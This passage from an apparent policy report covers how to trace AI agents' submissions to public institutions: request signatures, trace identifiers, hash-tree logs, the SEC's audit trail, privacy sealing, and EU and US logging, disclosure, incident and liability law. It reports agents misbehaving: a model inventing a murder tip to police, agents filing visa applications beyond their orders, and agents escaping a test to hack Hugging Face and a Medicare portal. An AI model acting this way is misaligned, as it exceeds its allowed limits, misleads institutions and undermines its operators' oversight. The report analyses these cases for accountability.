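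A valid signature proves that somebody holding the operator's key signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether a user authorised the request. The server gets a web address it can match to later requests, but an operator with a bad reputation can abandon that address and set up another.

The basic signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, where a report's text would usually be. It may cover little more than the name of the city's website. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different report until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They leave the body out because most automated requests only fetch pages. An operator whose agents file reports should include the optional digest, which ties the signature to the exact text.

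Operators periodically replace their keys and remove the old ones. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, long enough for an operator to remove a key. A city that wanted to use the signature as evidence would therefore need to store the public key with the signed report when the report arrived.

The draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, is dated September 1, 2026. It is not yet a standard, and it applies only to web requests. Many mail services already sign outgoing email, but the signature identifies the sending domain rather than the agent.

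### Trace identifiers and provenance records

The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard, in place since 2020, adds a line to each web request with a 32-digit hexadecimal code for the whole job and a 16-digit one for the current step. Software companies use it to follow one customer's order through dozens of their own programs. If an agent filed 25 reports during one task, all 25 could share the longer code, and the city would see at once that they came from the same task.

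The code is most likely to be lost when it passes between organisations. The standard allows a system to discard an incoming code and start a new one, to protect itself from misleading or harmful values sent by outsiders. Even if the city's web server accepted the code, the clerk's case-management program might never receive it. Putting the code in a form field would be cruder but more reliable, because it would stay with the report when someone forwarded it by email.

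Another W3C standard, PROV, stable since 2013, describes how things came about. Its three basic categories are entities (such as a report or an inspection order), activities (such as filing or ranking) and agents, which in PROV include people and organisations as well as software. Standard phrases connect them. For example, filing *generated* the report, Agent 7F3 *acted on behalf of* User 20518, and the ranking *used* the report. If both sides wrote their records this way, a program could join the records at the report and follow the chain in either direction.

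PROV supplies a common vocabulary but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it or that their records are correct. Workshop participants quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology said organisations have adopted provenance tools unevenly and apply them inconsistently.

### How an append-only log works

These records wouldn't settle a dispute if either side could secretly edit its own after an incident. An append-only log would reveal such edits, because people can add records to it but can't change or remove any without detection. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates browsers use to check which key belongs to a website. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google's sites. Engineers at Google then designed public logs of certificates, where site owners can look for any they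 never requested.

The logs depend on a hash function, *H*, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a comma in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. Publishing a record's hash therefore commits the publisher to that exact record without revealing it.

Suppose a city logs four reports, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root:

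*h*<sub>a</sub> = *H*(*a*), and likewise for *b*, *c* and *d*

*h*<sub>ab</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>a</sub>, *h*<sub>b</sub>) and *h*<sub>cd</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>d</sub>)

*R*<sub>4</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>ab</sub>, *h*<sub>cd</sub>)

This structure is a hash tree. (Certificate Transparency also puts one marker in front of records and another in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) The city signs the root and gives it to the operator and an outside auditor.

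To prove that report *c* is in the log, the city supplies only *h*<sub>d</sub> and *h*<sub>ab</sub>. The operator hashes its own copy of *c*, combines the result with *h*<sub>d</sub> to get *h*<sub>cd</sub>, and combines that with *h*<sub>ab</sub>. If the final hash equals *R*<sub>4</sub>, the log contains the report word for word. The proof stays short as the log grows. The city in the example receives 6,500 reports a year, and a proof for one of them would take at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. With a billion entries in the log, a proof would take 30 hashes.

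A second kind of proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. After reports *e* and *f* arrive, the new root is *R*<sub>6</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>ef</sub>). An auditor who kept *R*<sub>4</sub> needs only *h*<sub>ef</sub> to check this. If the city had altered report *b* in the meantime, the first four reports would no longer produce *R*<sub>4</sub>, and the check would fail.

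Most comparisons take a few more hashes. If the log had three entries when the operator last saw it, its root was *R*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>ab</sub>, *h*<sub>c</sub>). The city supplies *h*<sub>ab</sub>, *h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>d</sub> and *h*<sub>ef</sub>, and the operator can rebuild both *R*<sub>3</sub> and *R*<sub>6</sub> from these.

The city could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing one to the operator and the other to the auditor. Each log would pass every test on its own, but the operator and the auditor can detect the deception by comparing the roots they received. Roots for logs of the same length should be identical, and roots for logs of different lengths should pass the consistency check.

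### False and missing entries

A hash tree makes later changes to a report detectable, whether or not the report is true. If Philadelphia had logged the murder tip this way, the log would have proved that the tip arrived and that nobody had altered it since, but not that anyone had seen a suspect. Certificate Transparency has the same limit, because a certificate issued to an impostor can still be logged, and the domain's real owner has to notice it there. A log also can't prove that a clerk wrote down the reasons for a decision when it was made, only that the record existed when the city published the next root.

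The log also can't reveal something that nobody entered. Certificate Transparency deals with this through browsers, which show a warning page when a site's certificate has no evidence of logging. Chrome and Safari have required that evidence since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. A city can't refuse to act on a report of a fire just because the report wasn't logged.

Each log is a partial check on the other. If Fernway's log lists 25 reports and the city's lists 24, one has gone missing, and a proof from either log narrows down where it was lost. But both logs could omit the same thing. The 14 blocked exits that the agent passed over would appear only if Fernway had recorded the agent's search. If it hadn't, the city would have no reason to know that an entry was missing.

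### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets already have a large joint audit trail. One order to buy shares may pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. For decades, regulators reconstructed trading from questionnaires called blue sheets. An electronic version is still in use, but it covers only completed trades. From 1996 onwards, other systems added records of orders, each for part of the market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these records as cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

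The problem became urgent on May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of two regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. By the end of that May, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, had proposed a single audit trail. It adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012, and the exchanges reported the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) fully working in July 2024.

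The CAT matches records using what its designers call a daisy chain. Suppose broker A receives an order and sends it to broker B under the code A1. Both brokers report A1 to a central database. Broker B then sends the order to an exchange under the code B7, and both report B7. The database joins the reports that share a code and gives the whole chain one number. No firm needs to see the entire chain, but if broker B reports the wrong code, the chain breaks at that point.

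Time alone would not be enough to match records. The plan requires brokers' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time for electronic orders, exchanges' clocks within 100 microseconds, and clocks used for manual orders within a second. If two brokers' clocks are each off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, their records can reverse the order of events that happened almost a tenth of a second apart. A city could accept much larger errors, but in the earlier example, where a neighbour's report opened a case at 9:00 and the agent's arrived at 9:10, a 15-minute difference between clocks would have led to the wrong sender getting credit.

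In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but trading grew far more than expected, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The exchanges cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, and in March 2026 the SEC approved further savings.

Privacy caused a longer dispute. The original design would have stored investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers alongside their trades. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and the names and addresses of American investors in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they still held. The CAT now gives each customer a number that stays the same across brokers. An investigator can follow that number through the market but has to ask a broker for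 the customer's name.

Opponents have also gone to court, where one group disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the way the SEC had divided the system's costs. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, according to Newsroom America. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the database itself, with money from Congress, while exchanges and brokers kept reporting much the same data. The public has until January 25, 2027, to comment.

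The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, had asked for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which blames the current structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. Before the proposal, FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* quoted a critic, Schiffrin, who expected the SEC to "kill the CAT piece by piece" by removing functions to save money. The proposal keeps the reporting duty, which counts against that prediction, but the system would then depend on Congress to fund it every year.

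The CAT is a useful model for tracing reports from agents because it links billions of records a day from separate organisations without their seeing one another's files. It also shows why records of rejected items matter. Regulators use the CAT to investigate spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders and cancelling them before they go through. The blue sheets could not reveal spoofing because they covered only completed trades. Similarly, a city that kept only its inspection records could not tell which reports an agent had displaced.

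But the CAT covers firms that the SEC already regulates and can punish for not reporting, whereas anyone can write to a city. The CAT also doesn't record why a trader placed an order, so investigators still have to infer the purpose from the pattern of orders.

### Anonymous tips and personal data

The most serious objection is that a trail could expose people who need to stay anonymous. Someone who reports a violent neighbour or a dishonest employer may speak up only if nobody can find out who they are. The danger is greatest when the operator is the employer. If a nurse uses the hospital's own agent to report the hospital, the hospital can look in its operator log and see who complained.

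Logs would also contain personal information about people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agent becomes information about the person. An identity provider that checks every delegation token could learn which agencies a person had contacted, even if it never saw the messages.

One reply is to use a sealed identifier. The city receives a code in place of the user's name, and the operator or an independent custodian can link the two only under conditions set in advance. The CAT's customer numbers already work roughly like this. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifiable records only for a compelling need, with a third party's approval, or both. For a police tip line, the condition might be a judge's finding that the report was probably false and had put someone in danger, so the identity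 of a user who made an accurate report would stay sealed even if the report annoyed its subject.

The seal can be technical as well as legal. The operator could encrypt the user's name, send the encrypted copy with the report, and split the key among itself, a court and an ombudsman so that any two could decrypt the name together. The name would then survive if the operator deleted its logs, but the police could not read it on their own. South and colleagues mention another option, a credential that proves one fact without revealing others. With such a credential, a tenant's agent could prove that its user lives in the building without identifying the flat.

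A plain hash of a short report in the log can also reveal its contents, because anyone who suspects what the report says can hash their guess and compare. Adding a long random number to the report before hashing prevents this. If the law later requires the city to erase the report, the city can delete the text and the random number and keep the hash, which will no longer reveal anything about the report's contents.

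Even with sealing, an employer who knows which four people were on shift may identify a tip's author from its wording. A government could also later loosen the conditions for opening the seal, and a frightened witness cannot rule that out. If an agent uses the same code everywhere, an institution can link a person's separate complaints. Using a different code for each institution prevents that but also hides an agent that sends the same story to six of them. Institutions with vulnerable informants would still need a channel that accepts reports with no identifier, and agents could use that channel too.

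### Agents that do not identify themselves

An operator who wants to deceive a city will not sign its agent's reports. It can run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no company adds an identifier or keeps a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could watch for large deployments, which use a noticeable amount of computing power. That might catch an operator running thousands of agents, but not one whose agent sends the seven reports needed to make one inspection almost certain.

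The city can't treat a missing signature as a warning sign either. Suppose agents send 30 of its 125 weekly reports and sign 20 of those 30. The other ten are among 105 unsigned reports, 95 of which come from people. Meunier and Major argue that in web traffic generally, a missing signature is no evidence about the sender.

Identification is still useful for agents whose operators are honest but make mistakes. The Philadelphia tip came from such an operator, and a signature would have given the police a company to call if anyone had read the tip. The 20 signed reports would also let the city measure how agents from known operators affect its queue, though the result might not apply to the other ten, whose operators chose not to sign.

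A city could encourage signing by offering conveniences such as automatic updates on a report's progress. Offering faster inspections would be a mistake, because it would push residents without agents further down the queue and give dishonest operators a reason to obtain a signature.

### The cost to small institutions

Joint trails are probably within reach of a town council or a volunteer software project, because most of the CAT's large budget goes to handling volume. The 2025 budget divided by the previous year's 154 trillion events is about $1.60 per million events. If each of the city's 6,500 yearly reports had a 20-kilobyte record, a year's records would total 130 megabytes and fit easily on a phone.

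Staff time and old software are bigger obstacles. Somebody has to connect the web form to the case-management system, set rules for access, keep the signing keys safe and answer operators' questions. The maintainers of curl have at times struggled to read all their bug reports, and they would not welcome more requests asking what happened to each one.

A small institution could start with one optional field for a trace identifier, and store the identifier and arrival time with each report. The company that supplies its forms or ticketing software could check signatures and run the log for hundreds of clients at once, much as a few organisations run the certificate logs that millions of websites rely on. This would make the institution dependent on its supplier, and a breach at the supplier could expose every client's records. It would also leave out reports that arrive by phone or on paper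 unless staff typed in the identifier.

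## What does the law require the parties to record and report?

Most rules on AI incidents don't cover an agent that sends a false tip or a slanted set of complaints through an open form. Legislators wrote those rules to cover break-ins, catastrophic harm or a list of high-risk uses. The main exceptions are a White House demand that names no penalty and older laws against false reports, which apply only if a person knew the report was false.

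### Keeping logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically while they run. Both the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire and ambulance crews, or sets dispatch priorities. It also includes software that triages emergency patients. An ambulance service's logs should therefore help show why one call went ahead of another.

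Other sorting software is less likely to qualify. Annex III lists programs that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, which might include one that scores tips, but it does not list building inspections. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates. This exemption might cover a program that only sends a report to the fire-safety team, but not one that decides which fire engine leaves first.

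The AI Act does not yet require any European dispatch centre to keep these logs. Its high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include emergency dispatch. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

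The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a general consumer agent does not become high-risk just because it can also write to a fire inspector. In the warehouse example, these rules would not require the operator to record the 14 blocked exits that its agent passed over, although that record would reveal the selection.

The United States has no general federal rule on agent logs. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practices call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agent did. The practices would suit the Philadelphia tip, which came from a test, better than a report from somebody's personal assistant.

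Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant electronic records, and US federal courts can penalise it if it lets them disappear. This duty would protect the transcript of a false tip only after the company had found it. European privacy law, by contrast, requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

### Disclosing that an agent is acting

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk. It fairly clearly covers an agent that telephones a clerk. It less clearly covers an agent that fills in a web form, because the agent interacts with a page and the clerk may read the entry days later. The rule does not require the agent to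 reveal who runs it or whom it works for.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems already on the market get some extra time to comply. The mark is unlikely to survive in two sentences typed into a plain-text box.

The Article is stricter about the police's own software. Police can generally use AI to detect crime without telling the people involved, but this exemption doesn't cover systems the public uses to report offences. A police chatbot therefore has to tell a witness that it is a machine, while the witness's AI agent may be allowed to fill in the department's form without disclosing that it is an AI.

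A California law in force since 2019 bans bots that mislead people about being artificial, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence an election. It therefore doesn't cover bots that file complaints with an inspectorate for other reasons.

### Notices to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 17, 2024. It regulates both sides of an intake channel and deals mainly with legitimate inputs.

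Article 16 requires any service that hosts users' content to let people report illegal material electronically. The form must have space for an explanation, the exact location of the material, the sender's name and email address (except in reports of child sexual abuse), and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The service must confirm receipt if it has the sender's contact details, tell the sender what it decided, and say whether it used automation.

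Article 16 does not require the sender to say that an agent wrote the notice. The good-faith statement is also awkward if no human has read the notice. Presumably the person in whose name the agent sends it must hold the good-faith belief, in which case an operator should show that person the notice first.

If the service removes or restricts a post, Article 17 requires it to give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement covers the facts and rule the service relied on, any use of automation, ways to appeal and, where relevant, whether someone's notice prompted the decision. It identifies the notifier only when strictly necessary. Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can use the database to count removals, but not to tell whether a single agent prompted many of them.

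National regulators can name expert organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. Notices that an AI agent drafts for a trusted flagger would therefore also get priority. Trusted flaggers must publish a yearly report on their notices, and the regulator can suspend or revoke their status if too many notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

Under Article 23, which covers misuse, a platform must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices before it temporarily stops processing their notices, as the article requires. It has to consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of everything the person sent, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. A platform has good grounds to act if 300 of an agent's 1,000 notices are plainly baseless, but no grounds under this rule if all 1,000 are correct and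 merely concern one competitor. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on misuse and trusted flaggers.

### Telling the affected institution

Outside online platforms, incident-reporting rules come closest to requiring operators to admit what went wrong. The table shows how these rules would apply to a false tip like the one in Philadelphia, which harmed nobody.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from | Covers a harmless false tip? |
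|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House statement | AI companies, to the government and those affected | "Immediately" | October 9, 2026 | Yes, on a natural reading |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to a state office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Start of 2027 | No |
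| AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 | Probably not |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national regulators | Usually 15 days at most | December 2027 for most listed uses | No |

Only the White House statement calls for companies to tell the affected institution. Under the others, companies report to a regulator, which may or may not pass the reports on. Data-breach laws require companies to notify victims, but a false tip doesn't expose anyone's data.

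### The White House requirement

The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump set up to lead his administration's work on AI. It followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and other incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. In the statement, the group tells AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and work with those affected to prevent a repeat, and says that this "notification and remediation process is not optional."

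The demand covers legitimate input, since the applications that prompted it went through a public form and the State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that did not report. The statement also did not define an incident or set a deadline in days. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want the government's goodwill have a strong reason to comply, but it is hard to identify a law they would break by refusing.

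On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system for AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

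The voluntary practices appeared the next day. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as a case where an agent takes a significant action nobody told it to take and thereby undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications fit this definition well, because the agents had orders to use a practice site. The Philadelphia tip is a doubtful case, because Anthropic's instructions had not clearly ruled it out. An agent that reports a rival's real hazards with its user's approval would not qualify, because it breaks no limit.

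Officials discussed progress on national standards for developers' incident reports at a meeting on November 12, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force has also recommended leniency for some companies, but accounts differ on which ones. In discussing businesses that AI has attacked, Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report vulnerabilities and attacks in good faith. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) instead describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Newsroom America's account fits better with the Reuters article, which mentions protection for operators of critical infrastructure. If that account is right, a company whose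 agent sent a false tip would not benefit from the leniency.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

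### State laws and federal bills

California's law applies to companies that train the largest models. Its definition of "critical safety incidents" covers only events such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It does not cover a false tip about an old murder or a true report of a blocked exit.

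Much more dramatic events have also not met the reporting threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said this did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no known breakout has clearly met it.

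Federal bills pending in September included the Secure AI Development Act, which would make a National Security Agency review mandatory, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a response to hacking by agents (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If police searched an innocent person's home because of an agent's invented tip, the provider might have to report it even though officers made the decision, since indirect results count. An unread tip would not meet the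 definition because it leads to none of these results.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported the attack, and the AI Office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta write that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code, also covers incident reporting for these models. None of this helps much with legitimate input, which involves no security breach.

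Once an incident does qualify, providers must keep the documentation for at least five years, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That is ten times the minimum for ordinary logs from high-risk systems.

### Liability for a false tip that nobody intended

Pennsylvania's law on false reports closely fits the Philadelphia tip because it forbids pretending to give the police information about a crime. However, the person must know that they have no such information. England similarly makes it a crime to waste police time by knowingly making a false report, including one suggesting that the sender has information for an inquiry. The US federal offence of making false statements to the government requires the speaker to act knowingly and willfully.

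No law treats an AI model as a person who can commit these crimes, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have read the tip before it went out, so apparently no one was guilty. That could change if a user told an agent to invent a witness, because the agent would be only the means. An operator that knew its agents were inventing tips and left them running would also be at risk, and courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

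Computer-crime law fits even less well. Fischer and Presta explain that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorisation. But everyone is authorised to use a public tip form.

Agency law makes employers answer for employees, but it is hard to use against the operator of an AI system because it depends on a relationship between persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them and says that a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. An employer is also normally liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and many wrongs require a certain state of mind.

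Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. Agency law draws attention to agents that know more than their principals, exceed their authority or serve someone else. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties may work poorly on systems that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons people can't easily interpret. For instance, a fine may deter the company that operates a model but not the model itself, which owns nothing, so the case for liability is stronger against the company.

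If the law treats the agent as a tool, the injured party can sue its operator for negligence, which does not require anyone to have known that the tip was false. They have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied this approach to Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

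Anthropic could reasonably be called careless for letting a model complete tasks on random live websites without blocking police forms, but it would be difficult to show recoverable harm. Nobody acted on the tip, and even if detectives had spent a week on it, American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the ordinary cost of an emergency response or investigation from whoever carelessly caused it.

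A person wrongly arrested because of the tip would have a more sympathetic claim, but many American courts protect people who make honest mistakes in reports to the police, so as not to scare off witnesses. That reason is weak when the witness never existed, though it is unclear how a court would rule. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage caused by AI agents, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. This is a problem for the Trump administration, whose senior figures have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

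European law will soon be somewhat clearer about liability for physical harm. A directive covering products put on the market after December 9, 2026 treats software as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable for a defect even without being careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not staff time an inspectorate loses.

### Liability for true reports chosen to harm a rival

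Suppose an agent searches a district's safety records and, as its user wanted, reports only a competitor's 25 blocked exits. No false-report offence applies, because every statement is true. Truth also defeats a defamation claim and, in much of the United States, a claim for interfering with the competitor's contracts, because giving a third party truthful information is not improper interference. The doctrines on abuse of process and sham petitions are unlikely to help the competitor when the complaints are well founded.

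Agency law does not prohibit the agent's conduct either. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal, and this agent was loyal to its user. The city is a third party, so the agent would mainly owe it honesty. A true report meets that duty unless a form or regulation requires more.

The bakery that lost its inspection has an even weaker case. In the random draw described earlier, it would otherwise have had a 12% chance of inspection with one kind of software and a 40% chance with another. Civil courts normally ask whether something is more likely than not, so both chances are too low, and the claim would fail before a judge considered whether the agent's operator owed the bakery anything.

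Most of this protection is worth keeping because it also covers honest complainants. The important gap is in disclosure. If the city's form asked whether the sender worked for a competitor and whether they had chosen this site from a longer list, a false answer could fall under the laws on false statements. The city could add those questions without a new AI law.

### What would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia?

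Hoefer divides the delay into several periods. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more days to tell the police.

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so they could have affected only the last nine days of the delay. If the existing limits had covered the tip, California's 15-day limit would have changed nothing, a 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by six days, and a 24-hour limit would have shortened it by eight. The White House statement's standard of "immediately" might have removed nearly all nine days, but the statement came two days after Anthropic had told the police.

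Rules on keeping logs would have preserved the evidence but would not have required anyone to look at it. A six-month minimum would have covered the 72 days, and Anthropic had kept the transcript anyway. Labelling rules would have helped only if somebody had read the tip, and the notification was in a spam folder. Requiring a name and email address on the form, as platforms generally do for notices of illegal content, might have stopped the submission, although the model might have invented both.

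A duty to promptly review what agents send to outside institutions would have shortened the 72 days the most. A weekly review of submitted forms could have found the tip within about seven days. None of the laws described here clearly imposes such a duty for legitimate input. The monitoring teams that six companies have promised by December 31 could do these reviews if they look for wrongly submitted forms as well as break-ins.

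A notification rule would also need to specify whom to tell. After one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month, then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. A warning sent that way has to get through the same kind of filter and queue as the Philadelphia tip.
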